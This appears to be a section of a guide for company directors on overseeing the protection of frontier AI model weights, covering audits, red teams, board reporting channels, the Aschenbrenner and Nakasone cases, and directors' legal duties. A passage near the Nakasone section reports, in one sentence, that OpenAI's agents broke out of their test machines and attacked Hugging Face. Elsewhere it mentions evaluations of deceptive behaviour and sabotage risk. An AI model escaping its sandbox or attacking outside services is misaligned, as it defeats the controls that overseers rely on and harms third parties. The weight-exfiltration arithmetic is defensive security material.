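Red teams show what an intruder could do, while a *compromise assessment* searches logs and devices for signs that one has already broken in. RAND expects these searches to be frequent at SL3, and continuous at SL4 on every device with access.

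The SL3 benchmark includes two related checks. In one, the company keeps a protected master copy of all the software that guards the weights and regularly compares the running software with it. A difference may come from an intruder or a mistake, and the security team needs to know about both. The other is a *honeypot*, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if anyone does. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots don't work.

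Finding an intruder refutes the claim that a system was secure, but a search that finds nothing supports the claim only for the systems and period its logs cover. Microsoft ran into the limits of its logs when it tried to trace the theft of its signing key. Ninety days of clean logs can't rule out an earlier theft, so the report should state how far back the search went and which systems it could not cover.

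### Internal audit and outside evaluators

An internal audit department checks how well the rest of the company manages its risks, and it reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. Frontier AI companies may not, since most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on internal audit. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier AI company could set one up, but they didn't test their design, so their study can't show how many weaknesses the auditors would find.

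Audits can cover the models, the systems around them, and governance. Weight protection is part of the systems audit. The auditor checks whether the logs record what they should, whether staff act on alerts, and whether the response team can contain an intrusion in practice. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of this.

Governance audits, which examine who makes decisions and with what information, are cheaper and disturb engineers less, so a company may be tempted to do only those. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Before its 2017 breach, Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left known flaws unrepaired, which intruders exploited. An auditor who read only the procedures could have missed the problem.

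Staff auditors know the company and can work inside its protected systems, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the systems and may want to sell the company other services. Letting it examine the most sensitive systems also creates a new way for secrets to leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in specialists for particular jobs and can keep the most sensitive material in-house. Engineers who move into audit should not review controls they recently built.

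Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, which may be too slow here. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which criminals used its model but people still directed the operation. By November it described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the work, so an audit plan written that summer would have been out of date before winter. For sudden changes like this, Gomez and colleagues suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks, which give less assurance than a full audit. A board could order one after a serious incident or when a new data centre opens.

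Most outside evaluators who work with AI companies test the models. METR looks for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour, and Irregular for skill at hacking. This work matters, but it does not show whether somebody could steal the model. A director who hears that "independent experts evaluated the system before launch" should ask whether any of them examined the machines that hold the weights.

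How much of the evidence an evaluator saw also matters. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. That is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it makes the conclusion depend on the company's answers. The best evidence would come from outsiders with the skills of a good red team who inspect the systems themselves, give the directors their full report, and don't depend on management for next year's contract. The auditors required by Illinois law or promised in the White House accord could do some of this if the board instructs them to cover the security of the weights.

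### A worked example: 240 controls out of 262

Suppose that management reports 240 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set in place, or 92%, up from 70% in the spring. The missing 22 all guard the interfaces through which researchers work with the weights. (The company and its figures are invented.)

RAND describes three kinds of interface that would meet SL3's rule against easy copying. Researchers could use a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and found difficult to abuse. They could run any code they like on a server that lets data out only very slowly. Or they could work freely in an isolated room, where guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND warns that many existing ways of working, including popular software for finding faults in models and studying their inner workings, fit none of these because they give full access to the weights. In the example,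 researchers use that software every day, which is why the 22 controls are still missing.

RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. This company is 8% short of its target for controls, but 300 of its researchers, 15 times RAND's limit, can copy the model by running code that reads the whole file. The other 240 controls make it harder for a thief to get into a researcher's account, but most of them do little to stop a thief who is already in one.

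The rise from 70% is also less encouraging than it looks. People tend to finish the easy controls first, so the last 22 may take longer than the previous 57.

A director could ask these questions at the meeting:

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 22 controls are missing? | "All of them concern the research interface. Until we finish, 300 people can copy the newest model." | "They're the long tail. We prioritise by risk." | The full list of controls, with the system each one protects |
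| Who checked the other 240? | "Internal audit tested 60, including every one that touches the weights. Four didn't work, and we've taken them off the count." | "Each control's owner confirms it every quarter." | The auditors' test results |
| How much could researchers take out in a month? | "We tried it with a dummy file. One account removed all of it in an afternoon, and no alarm went off." | "Our policy forbids copying the weights." | The record of the test, with the matching logs |
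| Has anyone already used the gap? | "An outside firm is searching 14 months of logs. We have nothing from before that." | "We've seen no evidence of misuse." | The firm's report, including the systems it could not search |
| What protects the weights until the work is finished? | "From Monday, people will work on the newest model only in an isolated room. It will delay research by about three weeks." | "We've stepped up monitoring." | The dated change to the access settings |
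| When will you finish? | "Fourteen by March. The other eight need new debugging software, which two engineers are writing, so June at the earliest." | "We're on track for the end of the year." | The project plan, with every earlier deadline |

The poor answers may all be true, but unlike the good ones, they make no claim that evidence could refute. Most of the good answers contain bad news, and a director who punishes the CISO for it will hear fewer good answers next time.

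Once the company has limits on outgoing data, answering the third question takes some arithmetic. As an example, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte a month, with a cap of 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than 160 years to take out a two-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together could do it in 40 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief could compress them or take only a portion. The 50 accounts would then need four months or less. The board therefore needs to know the combined limit for all accounts, just as it needs the combined output limit for several sites.

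The board can also ask for a different figure. If 40 of the 262 controls protect the interfaces to the weights, this company has 18 of those 40 in place, or 45%. That figure is based on the same facts as the 92%, but it would have led to a different discussion at the board meeting.

### How bad news can reach directors

An engineer's security warning can pass through several people who each soften it a little, until it reaches the board as an amber rating on a slide. This happens more often than executives lying to the board about security, which few executives do. Directors need ways to hear the warning before it is softened.

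The simplest check is a private session with the CISO, without the chief executive in the room. It should take place at every board meeting, so that nobody takes it as a sign of trouble. Useful questions include what the CISO wanted in the board paper that isn't there, and which request for money or staff the company turned down. A CISO whose job depends entirely on the chief executive may still say little, so dismissing the CISO should require the board's approval. Security chiefs also want bigger budgets, so directors should check what they hear before acting on it.

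Audit findings should go directly to the board. For that to work, the directors must approve the audit plan, and the chief audit executive must not depend on the people under review for pay or promotion. A red team's contract can likewise require it to send its full report to a board committee on the same day the CISO receives it, so that nobody has time to soften it.

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else. RAND cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The SL3 benchmark includes a programme for staff to report any security risk to the company's leadership. The programme also needs to let staff report to a named director, in case they think the leadership is the problem.

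Governments sometimes learn of an intrusion before the company does, as the State Department did when Storm-0558 got into the department's email. An agency may brief only people with security clearances, so it helps if at least one director has one. Paul Nakasone, who used to lead the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). A director with a clearance might not be able to repeat what he hears in a briefing, but he can still take it into account when he votes.

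Companies also have to tell governments what they find. OpenAI's executives decided for themselves not to tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in to its messaging system. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to judge whether a foreign state was involved. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes reporting severe breaches, confirmed or suspected, to law enforcement.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

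Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling future AI systems, raised his security concerns directly with the company's directors. He and OpenAI disagree about what happened next.

He gave his account on a podcast in June 2024, and Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises it. He wrote an internal memo that called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then "hassled leadership about security", as he put it, and the leadership was very unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him an official warning and, by his account,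 told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. The blogger Zvi repeats this last detail in *OpenAI #8*.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). He says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says this was already public, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

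OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times*, in an article The Star reprinted, that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, including the 2023 break-in, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company", as CryptoSlate quotes her.

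The two accounts conflict even on the order of events. The *New York Times* reported that he had alluded to the 2023 break-in on the podcast. If OpenAI dealt with that break-in before he arrived, as it says, the break-in can't be the incident that happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He may have meant a different incident, or someone may have the dates wrong. Public evidence doesn't establish which is true, or why OpenAI fired him.

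A procedure agreed in advance would have helped whichever side was telling the truth. For example, a board can require a committee of directors to approve any warning or dismissal of an employee who has written to the board about security in the past year. If the employee did leak something, the committee will see the evidence and the company will have a record to cite. If the alleged leak is a pretext, the directors have a chance to stop the warning or dismissal.

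The board also has to assess the memo's claim that foreign spies could take the weights, which an outside red team can test no matter who makes it. According to Goldman, colleagues remembered Aschenbrenner as abrasive in meetings, which makes his warning easy to discount. Neither side's account mentions a red-team test, but the directors would have learned more from one than from any inquiry into his loyalty.

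## How much does experience of cyber oversight in other industries help?

Many directors of AI companies will have overseen cyber risk elsewhere, perhaps at a bank, retailer or software firm. That experience helps a good deal with threats from criminals and careless staff. It is a less reliable guide to how much damage a theft of model weights would do, who would be harmed, and what the company could do afterwards.

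### What ordinary oversight teaches

The standard American guide is the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (fifth edition, 2026), from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) and the Internet Security Alliance (ISA). ISA's board consists mostly of companies' security chiefs. The two groups want directors to treat cyber risk like any other business risk and to discuss it in financial terms.

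Ransomware comes first in the NACD and ISA toolkit. Criminals lock a company's files and demand payment for the key. In February 2024 such an attack on Change Healthcare disrupted the systems that handle medical claims and payments for one in three American patients. NACD and ISA advise boards to establish beforehand who decides about a ransom, how long the business can run without its systems, and whether it has backups that an intruder can't alter. Theft of customer data is another main concern because it brings fines, lawsuits and a duty to notify people.

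Management should also estimate the probable loss from each scenario in dollars and compare it with a limit the board has approved. One way to do this is FAIR, a method in which management estimates how often an event will happen and how much it will cost each time. The founder of the institute that promotes FAIR contributed to the handbook. Insurance covers part of the loss, and the board checks every year what the policy excludes. Since some attacks will succeed, the company rehearses its recovery.

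The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) covers many of the same topics in 22 short actions. Directors should receive formal reports at least quarterly, make sure the company rehearses its incident plan at least once a year, and talk regularly with the CISO. Their job is to check the work of the people who run security. Fourteen of the actions begin with "Gain assurance", which the code defines as getting confidence or verification, often through audits or outside reviews.

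### What carries over

The best reason to trust ordinary cyber oversight experience is that the lower security levels consist largely of things well-run companies already do. This is mostly true of RAND's SL1 and SL2 and, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, of the first two levels for research know-how.

A director from a supermarket would recognise most of the AI companies' failures in 2026 without knowing anything about AI. Somebody misconfigured a test network, staff read an alert and carried on, and a supplier's systems gave outsiders a way in. According to figures that NACD and ISA cite, the share of breaches involving a third party rose from 15% to 30% in a year. Because the security levels are cumulative, a company that fails in these ways can't reach SL3, however advanced its other defences are.

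The habit of insisting on independent tests carries over almost unchanged. In their advice on buying companies, NACD and ISA recommend technical testing as well as interviews, because even the most forthcoming security team may miss hidden risks. A team protecting model weights may miss them too, so a director can ask for an outside red team without accusing the CISO of lying.

Experienced directors also ask about exceptions. The handbook suggests asking what is not being reported and how the company learns from near misses. Directors who ask these questions at an AI company might get a list of researchers who can still copy the newest model.

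Protecting the CISO's access to the board matters in every industry, and other industries haven't solved this problem either. In an NACD survey, 37% of directors of listed companies said it was very or extremely important to improve the board's relationship with the CISO. In other industries, the danger is usually that the head of IT filters the CISO's reports, but at an AI company the person filtering them may be the head of research, whose experiments the CISO wants to slow down.

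Some of the handbook's advice fits an AI company badly. Its warning signs of an insider threat include odd working hours, unusual overseas travel and voicing disagreement with policies. Many AI researchers show the first two signs, and the third applies to Leopold Aschenbrenner and to any employee with a security warning that the board needs to hear.

### A loss that nobody can price

A bank can estimate next year's card fraud from thousands of past cases. For frontier weights there is no publicly confirmed theft to count.

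The absence of publicly known thefts puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Suppose twelve companies have each held valuable weights for three years, which makes 36 company-years. If each company had a yearly chance *p* of having them stolen, the probability of no thefts would be (1 − *p*)^36. This falls below 5% once *p* is more than about 8%, so an analyst might say the yearly chance is probably lower than that. But the calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only one in four does, the limit rises to about 32%.

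The cost is just as uncertain. Retraining a model might cost $100 million, while a stolen model that helped someone attack power grids might do $100 billion of damage. (These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative.) With a yearly chance of 0.1% and the smaller loss, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. With a chance of 30% and the larger loss, it is $30 billion. If a board paper puts the expected loss at $41.3 million, the directors should ask to see the range of estimates behind that figure.

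Estimates can still help a board compare two controls. If one closes twice as many routes to the weights as the other for the same price, directors can choose it without knowing the total loss a theft would cause.

Insurance helps less, because a payout can't recover stolen weights and insurers need data on past losses to set a price. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required cyber policies in its market to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks. Directors should still follow the handbook's advice to read the exclusions every year, so they know how little the policy would pay after a theft of weights.

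### After the copy is made

The handbook includes sample answers from management to the board's questions. In one, the company detects incidents in under two hours on average and aims to resolve those affecting its most critical assets within 24 hours. A retailer's board could be pleased with that, but a thief on a fast connection would have copied an entire two-terabyte model before anyone noticed.

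Suppose the company takes the full 26 hours (93,600 seconds) to detect and stop the copying. To keep the thief from finishing, the connection would have to be slower than

16,000,000,000,000 bits / 93,600 seconds ≈ 171 million bits a second.

Allowing for tenfold compression, as RAND does, lowers the limit to about 17 million. A director can do this calculation with the company's own response time to see whether its output limit is low enough.

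Backups are the main defence against ransomware, but every backup of the weights is another complete copy that someone could steal. The company needs a few in case of a fire or a failed disk, and it has to guard them as strictly as the original. Paying a ransom is also different, because a ransomware victim can see whether its files work again, while a company that paid a thief to delete stolen weights couldn't check that the thief had done it.

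The yearly rehearsal in the British code is worth keeping, but with a different scenario. Most rehearsals start after the damage is done, whereas this one could start during a theft, at three in the morning, with a third of the newest model's weights already stolen and the rest still being copied out. The board would learn whether the engineer on duty can cut the connection without permission, even if that stops a training run worth millions.

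### Whose loss counts?

The UK government's code defines *risk appetite* as how much risk an organisation will accept to reach its goals. That definition suits a shop, which suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft of weights would cost an AI company $2 billion and everybody else $50 billion. A new control costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points. It saves the company an expected $40 million, so a board that looks only at the company's finances would refuse it. Counting everybody's losses, the control saves an expected $1.04 billion, more than ten times its price. A careful loss estimate can therefore lead a board to the wrong decision if it leaves out losses outside the company. Management can show directors the estimate with and without those losses.

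Directors from the chemical, nuclear or airline industries may find this kind of risk more familiar than directors from retail. Their companies could also kill people who had never dealt with them, and regulators set minimum safety standards regardless of how much risk the company was willing to take. They may know less about hackers than retail directors do, but they are used to paying for protection that never shows up as profit.

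### An asset in daily use that states want

Most companies can keep their most sensitive data away from most of their staff. Hardly anyone at a supermarket, for example, needs to see customers' card numbers. At an AI company, the model weights are both the most valuable file and the researchers' main tool, so every control slows the company's main work. Directors who are used to treating security as a budget item should also ask how many days of research the company loses to each control.

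AI companies can buy less of the protection they need than companies in other industries can. For decades, banks have been able to buy tamper-resistant devices that hold their encryption keys, so a bank's board can fix a weakness in key storage by approving a purchase. The equivalent for AI chips is still immature, and the SL5 standard identified no product on sale that fully met its requirements. Comparisons with competitors, which NACD and ISA recommend, are therefore less reassuring than usual, because a company can match all its competitors and still be exposed if none of them has adequate hardware.

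Competitors are also a poor standard for comparison when the likely attacker is a state. Being better protected than other companies helps against a criminal gang, which may move on to an easier victim, but a state that wants a particular model won't settle for a different company's customer records. RAND notes that discussions of commercial security often leave out high-priority operations by states. The handbook does cover them, and reports that intruders linked to one state stayed undetected in American energy, water and telecommunications networks for over two years. But it is meant for thousands of companies, and for most of them a state is not the main danger.

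Guidance on AI for directors is aimed at the same readers. NACD and ISA's *AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) treats AI as a tool for both defenders and attackers. *How AI Impacts Board Readiness for Oversight of Cybersecurity and AI Risks* (Touhill, Kenyon and Sanna, 2025) is mainly for companies that buy AI systems, but it suggests that boards hire an independent technical adviser and that a technology committee can help companies that develop AI. A board responsible for model weights could use both.

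### Four kinds of experience

An AI company looking for a director who understands security will probably consider people from four industries.

| Background | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Realistic attacks on live systems, with a regulator following the repairs | Practice with losses that nobody can reverse |
| Defence and intelligence | Security clearances, isolated networks, knowledge of how states attack | Practice in serving millions of customers and competing for staff |
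| Cloud computing | Control over administrators and very large numbers of machines | Distance from the suppliers it would have to judge |
| Chip-making | Long experience of engineers leaving with designs | An asset that a thief can use almost at once |

**Banking.** The Bank of England introduced a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014. Specialists first study which attackers would target a bank and what methods they use. A second team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems, while only a few bank employees know about the test. The regulator sees the results and monitors the repairs. An AI company could copy nearly all of this, and a director who has been through it will know what a serious red team looks like.

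Banks can sometimes block or reverse a theft of money, though, while a stolen AI model passes through no intermediary that could stop it. In 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea tried to take almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. Other banks blocked most of the payments, and the hackers got away with $81 million.

**Defence and intelligence.** Officials from these fields have worked with clearances, windowless rooms and networks with no outside connection, so SL4 and SL5 will seem more familiar to them than to anyone else. But they may underestimate how such rules affect a company, because an intelligence agency doesn't have to answer questions from the public all day, and its staff can't take the same work to a competitor. Their experience also doesn't guarantee success, as the CIA's loss of its hacking tools showed.

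**Cloud computing.** Large cloud providers have had to work out how to run huge numbers of machines without letting any one administrator read everything on them. Protecting weights on a training cluster is a similar problem. But cloud providers make money by making systems easy to reach from anywhere, and the theft of Microsoft's signing key shows that even the biggest can neglect basic maintenance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also invested in the AI companies whose models they host, so a director from one of them shouldn't judge whether that company's data centres are safe enough.

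**Chip-making.** Chip companies have spent decades trying to stop engineers from taking designs to rivals, some of them with a state behind them. In 2020 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron, and paid a fine of $60 million. Prosecutors said that the technology was meant for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company with state backing. (A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.)

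The American government put Jinhua on its export blacklist in 2018, before any verdict. This cut the company off from machines it needed, and its plans to make memory chips stalled. A government would have less time to stop a thief from using stolen weights, because the thief needs only enough computing power to run them. A director from the chip industry will understand the risk from insiders well but may expect too much from courts and sanctions.

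A company still working towards SL3 would probably benefit most from the banker's experience of testing. One preparing for SL4 needs somebody who knows how intelligence services operate. The board could also hire advisers with either background, which is quicker than finding a director and easier to undo.

### Paul Nakasone at OpenAI

OpenAI chose a director with intelligence experience in June 2024, when it appointed the retired general Paul Nakasone to its board. He had led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and Cyber Command carries out the American military's operations in cyberspace.

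OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a sign of its commitment to safety and security. According to Fortune (2024), the company said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". Few other people could tell a board from experience what a state would try, how long it would persist, and which defences would slow it down. If management dismissed an attack as unrealistic, he would be well placed to disagree.

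The best-known critic was Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's documents in 2013. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote, as Roytburg (2024) reports. His objection was about trust in the company rather than the safety of its weights. People who confide in ChatGPT may not want a former head of the NSA on the board of the company that holds their conversations. Foreign governments that use OpenAI's models may have the same worry. The board had to weigh this against what Nakasone could teach it. (Snowden's own leak is also a reminder that the NSA has had trouble with insiders, though it happened five years before Nakasone took over.)

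A second reason for doubt is that OpenAI appointed the general while it was trying to quell criticism of its security practices, as the Sun Journal reported. A famous general can improve a company's reputation before he improves anything else. His power also depended on the committee he joined, which was about two weeks old and made recommendations to the full board. Its leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024), and a CISO would find it hard to bring a complaint about the chief executive to a committee he helps lead. The committee has since changed, and its chair is now Zico Kolter, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

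Nakasone also kept his posts at Vanderbilt, where he directs an institute on national defence. A director with other jobs sees only part of what goes on. Two years after his appointment, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test machines and attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell from the incident whether he gave poor advice or good advice that nobody followed.

Appointing a security expert to OpenAI's board was sensible for protecting weights, since OpenAI expects states to attack it and few directors know how states carry out such attacks. But the other directors may stop asking questions. NACD and ISA tell boards to consider whether appointing an expert gives one director a responsibility that the whole board shares. Directors could ask the expert to speak last on security, so that the others have to form a view first.

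### Do expert directors make companies safer?

The share of boards with a cybersecurity expert depends on how expertise is defined. In a random sample of 1,000 listed American companies, fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025). The handbook gives a figure of 86% for the *Fortune* 100, the largest American companies, but this includes companies that merely say they are looking for such expertise. By a stricter count, cited in an article published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, one of the 239 directors who sat on cybersecurity committees at 62 companies had formal education in the subject.

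*Inexpert Supervision*, a study in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 directors, some with cyber expertise and some without. It distinguishes substantive oversight from symbolic oversight, in which directors go through the motions. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post reports that even motivated, well-meaning directors often slip into symbolic oversight when they lack expertise. The post seems to summarise the same research, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Twenty interviews can show how oversight goes wrong, but not how often it does or whether it leads to more break-ins.

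Statistics on whether board expertise prevents breaches are mixed. Across 70,606 company-years between 2004 and 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches, companies with technology or cybersecurity committees and with technically experienced directors mostly had more breaches than others. This is probably reverse causation, with companies appointing experts because they are in danger or have just been attacked.

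An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 companies each face a 10% chance of a breach per year, 800 each face a 2% chance, and an expert director halves a company's chance. Half of the higher-risk companies appoint one, but only 5% of the others do.

| | Companies | Expected breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an expert | 100 in danger, 40 others | 5.0 + 0.4 = 5.4 | 3.9% |
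| Without an expert | 100 in danger, 760 others | 10.0 + 15.2 = 25.2 | 2.9% |

The companies with experts have more breaches even though each expert has halved the risk. Better detection can distort the figures in the same way, because a board that looks harder will find and report more breaches.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying experts who were appointed for reasons largely unrelated to a company's own risk. American states passed breach disclosure laws at different times, and the supply of directors with IT expertise then varied across states. An analysis that uses this variation finds that these directors reduce breaches, and that the breaches they don't prevent expose fewer records and cost less. Companies also add IT expertise after an attack, and then have fewer breaches.

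Companies can choose directors in response to the news as well as to their own troubles. The thesis *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills* finds that companies' preferences for IT-skilled directors changed after the well-known breaches at Equifax and the retailer Target, although these companies' own risk had not changed.

On balance, the evidence therefore suggests a real benefit, but breaches are too rare for any board to confirm it from its own experience. The 1,080 breaches amount to about 1.5% of company-years. If an expert halved that rate, a company would avoid about one breach every 130 years. Company size may matter too. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) points out that large companies have more resources for security but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change.

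These results come from breaches that companies noticed and made public. A state's theft of weights might never be noticed or made public, so the statistics are weak evidence about whether an expert director would prevent it. The case for putting an expert on an AI company's board rests more on the interviews, because a director who understands the answers is harder to satisfy with a dashboard.

### How little the law asks

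American law doesn't require a board to have any cyber expertise, or to disclose whether it does. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, proposed that listed companies disclose which of their directors had cyber expertise, but it dropped the idea from its final rule in July 2023. The SEC reasoned that managers design and run security, and that directors with broad experience of risk can often oversee them without being specialists.

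The SEC's final rule requires listed companies to describe each year how the board oversees cyber risk, and to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to investors. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety, which might well be the case for stolen weights. The rule doesn't cover privately held AI companies, though NACD and ISA think it raises expectations of private boards too.

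Directors also face little risk of having to pay for poor oversight, as the SolarWinds cases show. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 the world learned that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Three kinds of lawsuit followed:

- **Shareholders against the directors.** They sued on the company's behalf in Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home. They alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack came to light. The court dismissed the case in September 2022, and a higher court upheld the decision in May 2023.
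- **Shareholders against the company.** They claimed that it had misled investors about its security. SolarWinds settled for $26 million.
- **The SEC against the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown.** It sued in October 2023. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

The SolarWinds directors won in Delaware because the legal test is so lenient. Under the Caremark cases, named after a health-care company, shareholders have to show bad faith. In practice, they must show that directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. SolarWinds had assigned cyber oversight to board committees, and the judge thought the reporting was poor but didn't amount to bad faith.

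NACD and ISA cite this decision as a sign that the Delaware courts are expanding directors' liability. The court did treat cybersecurity as a serious risk, but the directors won, and a general counsel who uses the case to warn a board about liability should say so.

British law leaves directors with similar freedom. The governance code is voluntary for now, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Directors still have a legal duty to use reasonable care, though, and customers may start to require compliance with the code in their contracts. The European Union's NIS2 directive is stricter. It puts duties directly on the boards of the companies it covers, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

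In the SEC's case against SolarWinds, the main claims that survived the judge's 2024 ruling concerned a statement on the company's website that the SEC said overstated its security. An AI company that publishes a detailed account of how it protects its weights takes the same kind of risk, so its board should have somebody check each sentence against the systems it describes.

The case also gave CISOs a reason to be careful about what they write down, because the SEC used SolarWinds' internal messages and presentations as evidence. A CISO who fears being sued personally may prefer to give the board bad news vaguely, or only in conversation. The board can reduce that fear by promising in writing to pay the CISO's legal costs, and by recording in the minutes that the directors asked for a frank account.
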